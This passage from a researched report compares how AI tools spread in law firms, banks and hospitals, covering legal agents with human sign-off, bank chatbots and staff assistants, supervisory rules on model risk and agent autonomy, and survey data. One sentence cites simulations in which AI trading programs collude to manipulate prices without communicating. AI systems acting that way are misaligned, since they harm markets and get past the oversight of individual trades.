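Vendors now sell AI agents, which carry out a legal task over many steps instead of answering one question. In *How AI Agents are Changing the Way Lawyers do Legal Work* (2026), Harvey describes an agent that marks up the other side's underwriting agreement and lists the issues. Other agents compare a company's disclosures with current regulations and flag the gaps. RSGI found that 68% of the law firms and legal departments in its Harvey study were deploying agents built on Harvey, and 21% of the law firms were running more than 50. These are Harvey's customers, many of them large organisations, so the figures are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. They also do not measure how much work the agents do.

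The agents in these descriptions search databases, read files, compare clauses and write whole documents without anyone watching. They stop before anything leaves the firm, and a lawyer decides whether to send the contract to the other side, advise the client or file the brief. In Harvey's *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You*, Simon Newcomb, a partner at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, compares the agents to digital colleagues whose delegated work lawyers then verify. Another vendor, Mixus, builds the stop into its software. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) describes fixed gates that hold back an agent's output until a person signs off, and a record of who approved it. None of these agents is therefore autonomous by the definition used for Utah's prescribing AI.

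A lawyer's sign-off may mean less as tasks get longer. People at the Stanford meeting worried about lawyers rubber-stamping work without really reading it. An agent that reviews 500 contracts makes thousands of small decisions. Harvey's *Two types of legal work one agentic platform* describes a record of the work with judgment calls flagged for human review, but this relies on the agent to identify which decisions are judgment calls. A lawyer who reads only the flagged decisions approves the rest unread. Checking a random sample of the unflagged decisions, as lawyers do with predictive coding, would give an estimate of how many are wrong, but it would also bring back the statistics that few lawyers wanted to defend in court.

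## Chatbots and staff assistants in banks

Banks use customer chatbots, which answer the public without an employee reviewing each reply first, and staff assistants, which draft text for employees to check. The ten largest US banks all had chatbots by 2023, though many were fairly simple. Staff assistants came later, with large language models. JPMorgan Chase, the biggest US bank, expanded access to its assistant from 60,000 employees to 200,000 in about a year.

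### How a scripted chatbot answers

Bank of America put its assistant, Erica, into its phone app in 2018. Suppose a customer asks how much they spent on groceries last month. A scripted system such as Erica handles the question roughly like this:

1. The software compares the customer's words with a list of requests that the bank has prepared for, called intents, and picks the closest match.
2. It picks out the details, here the type of spending and the month.
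3. It looks up the figures in the customer's account.
4. It puts the figures into a reply that bank staff wrote and approved in advance.
5. If nothing on the list matches well, it asks the customer to rephrase, shows a help page or passes them to an employee.

Cruder chatbots offer a menu or react to keywords.

A scripted chatbot can misunderstand a question, but it can't make up an answer. Staff can therefore check its answers once, before launch, whereas a doctor has to check every note an AI scribe drafts. Erica is autonomous in the same sense as the diabetic eye exam, because nobody approves each reply. But the stakes are much lower, and customers can often tell when a reply about their own spending is wrong.

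### Why banks adopted chatbots early

About 98 million people, or 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chatbots answer at any hour, and the report cites an estimate that they save about $0.70 per interaction compared with human customer service.

A bank that pays for a chatbot also keeps the savings, whereas the clinics that bought eye cameras did not. The chatbot handles some calls before they reach employees, so employees don't have to change how they work. Banks could also buy a chatbot or build their own. JPMorgan and TD Bank used one from the vendor Kasisto, and Truist built its assistant on an Amazon product. Capital One developed its own, Eno, in 2017 and trained its algorithms on real customer conversations.

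### How much customers use Erica

By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's Erica, in more than a billion interactions. Customers had 676 million interactions with it in 2024 (Bank of America, 2025). In 2025, 20.6 million users had nearly 700 million interactions, an increase of under 4% (Bank of America, 2026). Growth has since picked up, with nearly 200 million interactions a quarter and 3.8 billion since launch (Bank of America fact sheet, late 2026).

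PYMNTS's *Bank of America's Virtual Assistant Reaches 2 Million Interactions Per Day* reports that 1.2 billion of Erica's first 2 billion interactions were prompts it sent to customers, for example about a subscription or a refund. The other 800 million were answers to customers' questions. If the split was the same in 2025, the average user got about 14 answers that year, or roughly one a month.

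Many people have tried Erica, but they use it lightly. Customers logged in to their accounts 14.3 billion times in 2024, about 21 times for every interaction with Erica. Nearly 50 million people had used it by August 2025, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). Fewer than half of them used it that year.

The savings are probably modest too. At a saving of $0.70 each, 280 million answers would be worth about $200 million a year only if each one replaced a contact with an employee, and many customers would otherwise have found the answer in the app themselves.

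### When the script runs out

Complaints to the CFPB also mention chatbots, mostly when a customer has a problem the chatbot isn't set up to handle. The customer can get stuck in what the CFPB calls a "doom loop". One person received a debt collection notice from a company they had never dealt with, and the company's online chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee after the virtual assistant sent them in circles.

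Payment disputes are a particular problem because banks have a legal duty to deal with them. A chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words, and people with limited English are less likely to use them. If the chatbot misses the dispute, the customer loses time and the bank may break the law.

Complaints are good evidence of how chatbots fail, but not of how often they do. The CFPB cites one survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot were left more frustrated and 78% still needed a human. At Bank of America, 86% of clients rate their digital experience at least 9 out of 10, though that score covers all of the bank's digital services, not just its assistant Erica.

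Chatbot failures don't seem to have slowed adoption. Customers lose time and sometimes money, while the bank saves on staff. The CFPB points out that when people open an account, they often can't tell how limited the chatbot is, and find out only when something goes wrong. A bank may therefore lose few customers over a poor chatbot.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that its assessment had been wrong.

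The bank's own figure should have raised doubts, because at eight minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 270 hours, the weekly work of seven or eight people. The bank reversed the job cuts but kept its plans for AI. In early 2026 it hired its first chief AI officer, from Lloyds Banking Group, to expand its use of AI in services for customers and employees, according to CIO Dive.

### Generative models and bank customers

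A generative chatbot writes a new reply each time, so a bank can't approve all its answers in advance. The CFPB warned in 2023 that such chatbots sometimes give wrong information, and that a bank may be liable if the law required the information to be accurate. No employee would be there to catch the error, and a customer asking about a loan may not know enough to spot it.

A bank can get some of the benefit of a language model by using it only to work out what the customer wants, then sending an approved reply. Wells Fargo announced in October 2022 that its assistant, Fargo, would use Google's language models to process customers' requests. Chatbots that work this way should get stuck less often than keyword systems, but they still can't help with a problem the bank has not prepared for.

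The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British finance, published the best recent figures in October 2026, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises them. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 16% used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year. The share of firms with a generative chatbot for customers could be lower than these figures suggest, because some of the agents may only send notices and emails, or higher, because firms may not class some chatbots as agents.

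A year earlier, the FCA had expected faster progress. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, predicted in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that consumer-facing agents would arrive "in earnest" in early 2026.

### JPMorgan's LLM Suite

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, JPMorgan restricted its employees' use of the chatbot. This closed off the route by which many lawyers began using AI without their firm's approval. The bank then began building its own portal, called LLM Suite. It spread quickly once it was ready:

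| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 60,000 with access |
| May 2025 | 200,000 using it |
| September 2025 | About 250,000 with access, half of them using it daily |

The May figure comes from American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*, and the September figures from CNBC's *Here's JPMorgan Chase's blueprint to become the world's first fully AI-powered megabank* (2025). Half of 250,000 is 125,000 daily users, around 40% of the bank's workforce of just under 320,000. About 12% of US workers used generative AI daily at the end of 2025, though JPMorgan has a much larger share of office workers than the economy as a whole.

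Employees choose from several language models, including OpenAI's, in one portal. The bank tests each model's security and which tasks it suits before adding it. It is also gradually connecting its own databases, news subscriptions and transcripts of earnings calls. Before it connects a source, it checks who is responsible for the data and whether they contradict another source. The bank's lawyers use LLM Suite to analyse contracts, and its bankers use it to draft emails, reports and client presentations.

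Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, gave American Banker three main reasons for building the portal in-house:

- **Data.** JPMorgan wanted to know where its information went. It doesn't let outside companies train models on its data, and this covers the prompts that employees type, which often contain confidential details.
- **Price.** Most AI assistants charge a fee for each user, so managers ask whether each person will use the tool enough to justify the fee. At $30 a month, licences for 250,000 people would cost $90 million a year, whether they used the tool or not. With its own portal, JPMorgan pays only for the computing that employees use.
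- **Choice of model.** The bank expected different models to be good at different things, so it designed the portal to let it swap them.

Price probably matters most for how fast a tool spreads. A per-user fee makes a manager decide who gets access, and people who would have found an unexpected use for the tool may never get it. The fee also delays adoption, because managers want evidence of a return before they pay and can't get that evidence until people have used the tool.

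Hospitals mostly got their AI for messages and discharge summaries from their record vendor. JPMorgan built its own portal, but most banks lack the money and engineers to do that. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, whose company Evident ranks banks on their use of AI, says JPMorgan set up an AI research lab around 2017 and that banks starting now have "a mountain of work to do". Even JPMorgan got its models from suppliers and built only the portal and the connections to its data.

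Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer, said that employees gain one or two hours of productivity a week on average, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week. That figure may be too high, because she was describing her own project, and doctors who used AI scribes estimated savings several times larger than the measured ones. Daily use by half the staff is better evidence that they find the tool helpful, though a daily user may only be polishing one email a day.

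### Morgan Stanley's assistant for advisers

Morgan Stanley, which manages money for wealthy clients, started with an assistant that did one task for one profession: answering financial advisers' questions. The bank was testing the tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, by 2023 and gave it to its advisers that September. Like the legal research tools, it bases its answers on passages found by a search, in this case of about 100,000 of the bank's own research reports and other documents. The adviser then decides what to tell the client.

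OpenAI has reported that more than 98% of adviser teams actively use the assistant. A team counts even if only one member uses it, so the share of individual advisers is probably lower. In 2024 the bank added Debrief, which records video meetings if the client agrees, writes up the notes and drafts a follow-up email for the adviser to edit. It does much the same job as an AI scribe.

Both banks reached most of their intended staff, although Morgan Stanley bought its model from one supplier and JPMorgan built a portal to models from several. A bank can therefore spread an assistant quickly with or without building it in-house. In both projects, the bank approved the tool, connected it to its own documents and gave it to people who already read and write for a living. Those people can check the output before it reaches a customer.

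### Model risk management

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent. A faulty model can lose a lot of money or treat customers unlawfully, so supervisors expect banks to test their models and keep records of how they work. This is called model risk management. For a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default, it involves roughly the following:

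1. The developers write down the model's purpose, data and assumptions, and test it.
2. Validators examine whether the method makes sense, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default and 60 defaulted, it predicted half the true number.
3. The bank keeps checking after launch, because borrowers and the economy change.
4. Managers decide who is responsible for the model and who may approve changes. Models from vendors need the same attention.

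Validators cannot easily test a language model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, because a task such as summarizing a contract may have many good answers. The same question can also produce different answers on different days, and the supplier may update the model.

US supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains the change. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so a chatbot with a simple menu would not count as a model, but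 one that uses machine learning to recognise requests might.

The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and changing fast. Banks don't have to follow the guidance even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise them if they don't. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools are still subject to supervision because banks' general duties to manage risk apply to them.

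It is hard to say how much these rules slowed generative AI. The 2011 guidance was in force throughout the rollout of LLM Suite, so it didn't prevent that staff assistant. It may have discouraged banks from using language models for lending decisions or customer advice, but their own fear of costly errors would have discouraged them anyway.

Supervisors are now paying more attention to banks' use of AI. In April the three federal bank agencies said they would formally request information on it, including on generative AI and agents, and The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators had signalled closer scrutiny. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, according to Pape (2026).

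### How much AI decides alone

The British surveys suggest that most financial firms use AI and very few let it decide alone. The share of responding firms that used AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, although the regulators warn that different firms answered each time. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, reported in 2024 that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. Insurers and banks may differ, so these figures don't show that British banks are ahead of European ones.

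The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also covered how much decision-making each AI system automated. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only about 2% were fully autonomous. Most uses were of low importance to the firm, for example because they affected few customers.

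That 2% is a share of uses, so it doesn't measure how many decisions AI makes. A single fraud system that blocks suspicious card payments can make millions of decisions a day, while a firm may have dozens of small tools that only advise. Banks used AI to detect fraud for years before generative AI arrived. Fraud detection suits automation because a wrongly blocked customer can usually confirm the payment within minutes.

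The 2026 survey raises doubts about how well firms can check the AI systems they use. Suppliers provided 39% of the systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the same survey. While 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported continuous monitoring or regular reviews of their systems.

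### What bank agents may do

The same survey covers AI agents. Of the 105 firms with full answers, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators also asked what the agents were allowed to do:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone in some cases but need approval in others | 22% |
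| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The categories overlap because a firm can have several agents. The last row represents about two firms. The first row may include tools that only search and summarise, so 46% is probably a better estimate of the share of firms with agents that act on other systems.

Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and writing software, where an employee usually sees the result before a customer does and can undo it. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. CNBC reported in September 2025 that JPMorgan had begun giving agents multistep tasks to do on behalf of employees.

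In November 2026 the OCC published a framework that its examiners can use to review banks' AI agents. Like the April guidance, it doesn't bind banks. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order by President Trump. OCC staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

According to the OCC (2026), the main principle is that controls on an AI agent should grow with the harm it could do, not with how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Before launch, a bank might write down what the agent is for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or stop it.

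Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two kinds of human control in the framework. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person watches the agent and can step in.

Suppose a bank uses an agent for disputed card payments. It can read the customer's transactions and draft a letter, but it cannot access savings accounts. It may refund up to $50 without approval, while a person monitors the total refunded and can switch the agent off. An employee must approve larger refunds.

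The $50 limit determines how much labour the agent saves. If it handles 1,000 disputes a day and an employee needs three minutes to approve each refund, approving all of them takes 50 hours. If 80% fall below the limit and need no approval, approving the rest takes 10 hours. But the agent could then make 800 wrong refunds in a day before anyone noticed a fault, costing up to $40,000. A bank can absorb that loss on refunds, but the same arrangement for large transfers could be ruinous.

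Other surveys give different counts of agents in use. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the British law firm Burges Salmon, describes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond pilots. The firm thinks most of the 21% were financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy.

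The 93% is probably so far from the British survey's 2% because the two measure different things. If "autonomy" includes acting within fixed rules, about 58% of the Alliance's firms had autonomous agents (93% of 62%), not very far above the British 46%. The British question about broad autonomy is more useful for judging risk, although a sample of 105 firms could miss some bolder ones.

Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is clearer in British banking than in Utah's prescribing pilots. Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply existing rules, including the consumer duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. But this accountability also gives the executive responsible for an agent a personal reason to keep its permissions narrow.

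Banks have been especially careful to keep trading decisions with people. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. In simulations by Wharton School researchers, trading programs that reacted to one another's moves could end up manipulating prices together without ever communicating. Having a person approve each trade may not prevent this, because each one can look reasonable on its own.

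## What the fast cases share and the slow ones lack

Hospitals, law firms and banks have different regulators, customers and budgets, so comparing an AI scribe with a bank's chatbot reveals little about why one spreads faster. Comparing several tools in the same organisations at the same time is more informative. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) does this for US hospitals.

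### One survey of 37 uses of AI

In autumn 2024, Poon and colleagues surveyed the Scottsdale Institute's members, 67 non-profit US health systems. The 43 that completed the survey represent 856 hospitals, about 14% of the US total, according to the Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation*. For each of 37 uses of AI, a system reported no activity, a development project or pilot, deployment in limited areas, or full deployment. Four of the uses were:

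| Use | Any activity | Deployed in at least some areas | Fully deployed | High success, for the whole category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | 100% | 60% | 14% | 53% (clinical documentation) |
| Imaging | 95% | 90% | 40% | 19% (diagnosis) |
| Early detection of sepsis | 88% | 67% | 48% | 38% (risk scores) |
| Help with patient messages | 93% | 51% | 14% | not reported |

Two much older tools were more widely deployed than scribes, but scribes nearly caught up with one of them, sepsis scores, in about two years. Scribes were also the only one of the 37 uses that all the health systems were working on. Poon and colleagues think the spread of scribes compares well with that of CT and MRI scanners in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2026 clinical note-taking was still the most common use of AI in a survey of health systems, at 68%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges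 in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

The same 43 health systems, with the same regulators, insurers and budgets, made different choices about different tools. Differences between hospitals in wealth or willingness to experiment therefore can't explain the gap between scribes and imaging.

The survey does not control for the age of the tools, and its respondents run hospital technology. Half were chief medical information officers or had similar titles, and they may rate a project more favorably than the nurses who get its alerts. The samples are also small. About 21 of 40 systems reported high success with documentation, 13 of 34 with risk scores and 5 of 26 with diagnosis. The gap between documentation and diagnosis is probably not due to chance, but the gap between documentation and risk scores could be.

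Each success rating covers a category of tools. Clinical documentation also included nursing notes, care plans and registry data, but very few health systems had deployed any of those, so the 53% probably reflects mostly scribes.

Help with messages was almost level with scribes in 2024, but a year later it was well behind them in the national hospital survey.

### Eleven tools side by side

The next three tables cover the main tools from all six cases. The first is about the people who work with the tool.

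| Tool | Whose work it reduces | Who approves each output | Cost of checking | Fit with existing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | Doctor's | Doctor | Low, since the doctor was in the room | Good |
| Sepsis scores | Nobody's, and alerts add work | Nurse or doctor decides whether to act | High, since someone must assess the patient | On the usual screen, but an extra task |
| Draft replies to patients | Clinician's, in part | Clinician | Medium, since the clinician may need the record | Good |
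| Older mammography software (CAD) | Nobody's | Radiologist | Medium, since each mark needs a second look | Good |
| Stroke triage | Stroke team's | Specialist | Low, since one image settles it | Good |
| Autonomous eye exam | Eye specialist's, and it adds work for the clinic | Nobody | High, since clinic staff can't read the image | Poor |
| AI prescription renewals in Utah | Doctor's | Doctor at first, later nobody | High, since the chatbot may not have asked | Outside the clinic |
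| AI for legal drafting and research | Lawyer's | Lawyer | Low for a letter, high for case law | Good |
| Predictive coding | Document reviewers' | Lawyer | High, since it takes statistics | Poor, since the other side can object |
| Bank chatbots | Call centre's | Nobody, though staff approve scripted answers | Low, since staff check the script once | Good |
| Bank staff assistants | Employee's | Employee | Low for routine text | Good |

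The second table covers how organisations get the tool, what they gain and what they knew beforehand.

| Tool | Bundled with an existing product | Money | Proof before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | Not at first | Hospital pays and may bill more | Weak |
| Sepsis scores | Yes | Modest cost | Vendor's own figures |
| Draft replies | Mostly | No extra income | Weak |
| CAD | No | Medicare paid extra per mammogram | Weak |
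| Stroke triage | No | Medicare supplement, or public funds in England | Moderate |
| Eye exam | No | About $45 per exam for the clinic | Strong on accuracy |
| Prescription renewals | No | Patient pays | Weak for this task |
| Legal AI | Sometimes | Firm pays and may lose billable hours | Mixed trials, mostly with students |
| Predictive coding | No | Fewer billable hours | Strong |
| Bank chatbots | No | Bank pays and keeps the savings | Little published |
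| Staff assistants | No | Bank pays and keeps the savings | Little published |

The third gives the spread on three of the four measures. Almost nobody has measured the fourth, reliance, in a way that allows comparison.

| Tool | Organisational adoption | Individual use | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | 73% of US hospitals after about two years | 21% to 79% of clinicians in large rollouts | 20% to 70% of visits, on different definitions |
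| Sepsis scores | 67% of surveyed systems after six years | Not reported | Software scores patients automatically |
| Draft replies | 42% of US hospitals after about two years | Not reported | 12% to 58% of drafts |
| CAD | Not reported | Not reported | 74% of Medicare screening mammograms after ten years |
| Stroke triage | 5% to 77% of English stroke hospitals in three years | Not reported | 54% of stroke patients at 26 of them |
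| Eye exam | Not reported | Not reported | Probably under 1% of Americans with diabetes after five years |
| Prescription renewals | Pilots in one state | Too few to tell | Too few to tell |
| Legal AI | 46% of firms in one survey | About 70% weekly after three years | Not measured |
| Predictive coding | Still uncommon four years after a court approved it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bank chatbots | All ten of the largest US banks | 37% of Americans in 2022 | About one answer a month per user at Bank of America |
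| Staff assistants | Most large rollouts quick | Half of those with access daily at JPMorgan | Not measured |

### Burden relieved

The health systems in the Scottsdale survey mostly wanted AI to help their staff. Reducing caregivers' burden and improving caregivers' satisfaction was among the top two goals for 72% of them, compared with 56% for patient safety and quality. Few chose finances. However, many of the respondents were clinicians, and a finance director might have answered differently.

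To spread fast, a tool has to benefit the people who must change their habits to use it. A sepsis score may help patients and the hospital's ratings, but it gives the nurse another alert. An AI scribe helps the doctor who turns it on. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites a 21.2% reduction in burnout at Mass General Brigham after 84 days.

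Doctors also have less reason to resist AI that writes notes than AI that diagnoses, because their income doesn't depend on typing notes. *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"* (Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, 2024) summarises an argument by the economists David Dranove and Craig Garthwaite that AI that diagnoses could move work from physicians to cheaper staff, yet hospitals need physicians' cooperation to adopt it.

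CAD doesn't fit this predictor well because it spread widely without relieving anyone of a disliked task. Draft replies have spread less than it would predict. Clinicians dislike answering messages, but a tool also has to do enough of the work to help them.

### Sign-off and liability

Hospital leaders say they want a person to approve what AI produces. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a November 2025 survey in which they considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings. The survey is modest evidence because Carta Healthcare, a vendor, released it, but the two autonomous medical tools in the tables have also spread least. Bank chatbots act without approval too and have spread quickly, but a wrong answer about grocery spending does little harm.

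A professional's sign-off does not guarantee that a tool will spread fast, however. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 US physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. A doctor would sign the prescription, as with a scribe's note. Yet the physicians said unclear liability would lead them to avoid the tool's output. They were reacting to a scenario, so they might behave differently with a real product.

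A tool that recommends drugs probably differs from a scribe in what the doctor signs. A scribe's note records what the doctor already saw and decided, while a drug recommendation is a new opinion, and the doctor has to defend following or rejecting it. *Explainability matters* (2025), on liability rules in health care, argues that following the machine looks legally safer for the practitioner. If so, using the tool at all leaves the doctor less free to disagree with it.

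Vendor liability has not been enough to make a tool spread fast either. The maker of the autonomous eye exam accepted liability, but few clinics bought the exam.

### Checking cost

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure how much checking AI needs in regulated finance. The independent researcher ran six document tasks, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances, on four language models. Each model worked in three set-ups, which makes 72 combinations, and did everything three times. Ahuja then judged each combination in two ways:

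- The demonstration test was one correct run on one case, which is roughly what managers see in a sales pitch.
- The production test required at least 99% accuracy across all runs, the same output each time, citations that exist in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the first test and 32 passed the second. When a tool gave no confidence score, a person had to review all of its output because they had no way to choose what to skip. Asking the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share of output needing review to 49% and kept remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 combinations. Having the tool check its own work cut that share to 44% but kept errors within the limit in only 16 of 20.

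The time an AI tool saves depends on how long its output takes to check and how much of it needs checking. Suppose a task takes P minutes by hand, a check takes C minutes, and a person checks a share r of the output. Ignoring the time to fix errors, the tool saves P − rC minutes per task. If copying the terms of a fund takes 10 minutes and checking them takes 2, the tool saves 8 minutes even when someone checks everything. If judging a client's legal category takes 10 minutes and checking the AI's judgement takes 9, it saves only 1 minute. Checking half of the answers would save 5.5 minutes per task, but that is safe only if the reviewer knows which half to check.

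The stated confidence barely distinguished correct summaries of long documents from incorrect ones, so a reviewer would have to check them all. Ahuja chose the tests and used mostly synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. The exact percentages may not carry over to other tools, but the arithmetic should still apply.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument. AI agents make it easier to connect outside services, but customers gain less from this if they can't easily check that the work meets their standard.

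The cases mostly fit the predictor, but legal research fits less well, since lawyers use AI for it despite invented citations. Many of them seem either to use AI only for work they can check, such as emails, or to skip the check and accept the risk.

Scribes' drafts may also take longer to check than the table suggests. *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At 16 visits a day, that is 72 minutes of editing. Clinicians may be faster when editing notes on their own patients, but few studies have measured this.

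### Workflow fit and bundling

Many of the professionals whom Yu and colleagues interviewed found poor integration with their existing work a significant barrier. But there is only weak evidence that good integration is enough. Sepsis alerts and draft replies appear on screens that staff already have open, and staff often ignore them. Lawyers took up general chatbots that had no connection to their firm's software. A tool can spread despite needing an extra browser tab if it is useful enough, at least when nobody has to connect it to anything.

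Bundling mainly gives people access to a tool, as the draft replies showed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, confirms that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used.

### Payment

CAD is the clearest case of payment spreading a tool of little or no value. But payment predicts less well which of several profitable tools comes first. HealthLeaders reports that, among health systems that measured their return on an AI tool, 70% got at least a twofold return on software that predicts which claims insurers will deny, 66% on billing-code tools and 61% on scribes. Scribes still rank first in adoption, so returns don't decide the order. In the Scottsdale survey, coding tools led scribes on full deployment (24% against 14%) but trailed them on deployment of any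 kind (45% against 60%).

Economists who studied medical AI before the scribe boom disagreed about whether payment held back its adoption. At a conference in September 2022, Dranove and Garthwaite emphasised the incentives of doctors and hospitals, while Nikhil Sahni and colleagues blamed management rather than payment schemes. Two other papers stressed poor access to patient data and uncertainty about regulation. In one comment, a team from Duke Health noted that most health system uses of AI generate no financial value under fee-for-service payment.

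The economists were probably right about the four barriers to diagnostic AI, but ChatGPT came out two months later, and note-taking scribes then avoided most of them. Scribes did not threaten doctors' incomes, required little reorganisation, worked from a conversation instead of a hospital's historical data, and needed no FDA clearance.

### Proof of benefit

Two of the best-tested tools, the eye exam and predictive coding, are among the slowest to spread, while scribes spread on the basis of pilots and enthusiasm. Better evidence on scribes came later. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI documentation, cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies. Across 14 of them, scribes reduced documentation workload by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93), a moderate to large effect. But the results varied considerably, and most of the studies were of low quality.

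Vendors run large trials when a regulator, court or sceptical profession demands them, and those tools would have spread slowly anyway, so these cases don't show that proof slows a tool down. A vendor has less need of a trial when users can see in an afternoon whether the product works. Good evidence may well help a difficult tool spread faster than it otherwise would, but no case here tests that.

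The Scottsdale respondents did care whether tools worked. 77% put immature AI tools among their top two barriers, ahead of cost (47%) and regulatory uncertainty (40%). Only 17% named clinicians' reluctance to use the tools. Hospitals seem to judge quality more by their own pilots than by published trials.

### Who gains, who signs and who checks

Three conditions together explain most of the cases, though no single one explains them all. A tool spreads quickly when the person who decides whether to use it gains from it, would have signed the result anyway, and can check it with little effort. AI scribes, stroke triage, everyday legal drafting and bank staff assistants meet all three conditions, and each spread quickly by at least one measure.

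CAD, sepsis scores and bank chatbots became common without meeting all three. In each case, the institution gained from the tool. Clinics earned more per mammogram, hospitals wanted better sepsis ratings, and banks saved on staff. The institution could also adopt the tool itself, without waiting for each professional to choose it.

Whether an institution adopts a tool therefore depends mostly on what the institution gains and how easily it can get the tool. Whether professionals use it, and how much, depends more on what they gain themselves, what they are responsible for and how much effort checking takes. That would explain why many hospitals switched on draft replies but clinicians used few of them, since the drafts saved them no time.

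The eye exam lacks nearly all the features the fast cases share. Utah's renewal service is harder to classify because doctors might gladly give up the task, but the state's rules still limit how far the service can go.

Yu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a partly similar view by asking professionals. Between October 2023 and October 2024, they interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or public services, or who had studied such workers closely. They found four factors that shape whether a professional chooses to use AI:

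- their own experience and habits
- what they think of the tool
- what could happen to them if it goes wrong, and how it changes their workload
- what it could do to others, such as patients, clients or employers

The researchers then compared the same use of AI across fields. Journalists, lawyers and public officials used AI to search and analyse large sets of documents, but doctors seldom used it to review patients' histories, though it could have saved them a lot of work. Doctors were less sure that the tools were safe and worried more about malpractice. One public health worker explained that when AI suggests a wrong spreadsheet formula, the user knows at once because the formula doesn't work, but nothing alerts the user when a fact is missing from a patient's history.

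Liability was a major concern for the doctors. One interviewee would not want an algorithm's instructions unless its maker also took over the liability. Another pointed out that in legal practice, a vendor may compensate a firm for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer still answers to the client.

The study's other comparison has held up less well. Interviewees in every field except law described using AI to adapt messages for different audiences. By autumn 2025, letters and emails were among the documents legal professionals most often drafted with general AI tools. The tasks are not identical, but lawyers clearly became more willing to let AI help with their writing. The study included only two people from law and none from banking, and all its participants already had experience with AI, so it is better evidence of which concerns exist than of how much each one matters.

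### Replacing a task or redesigning a system

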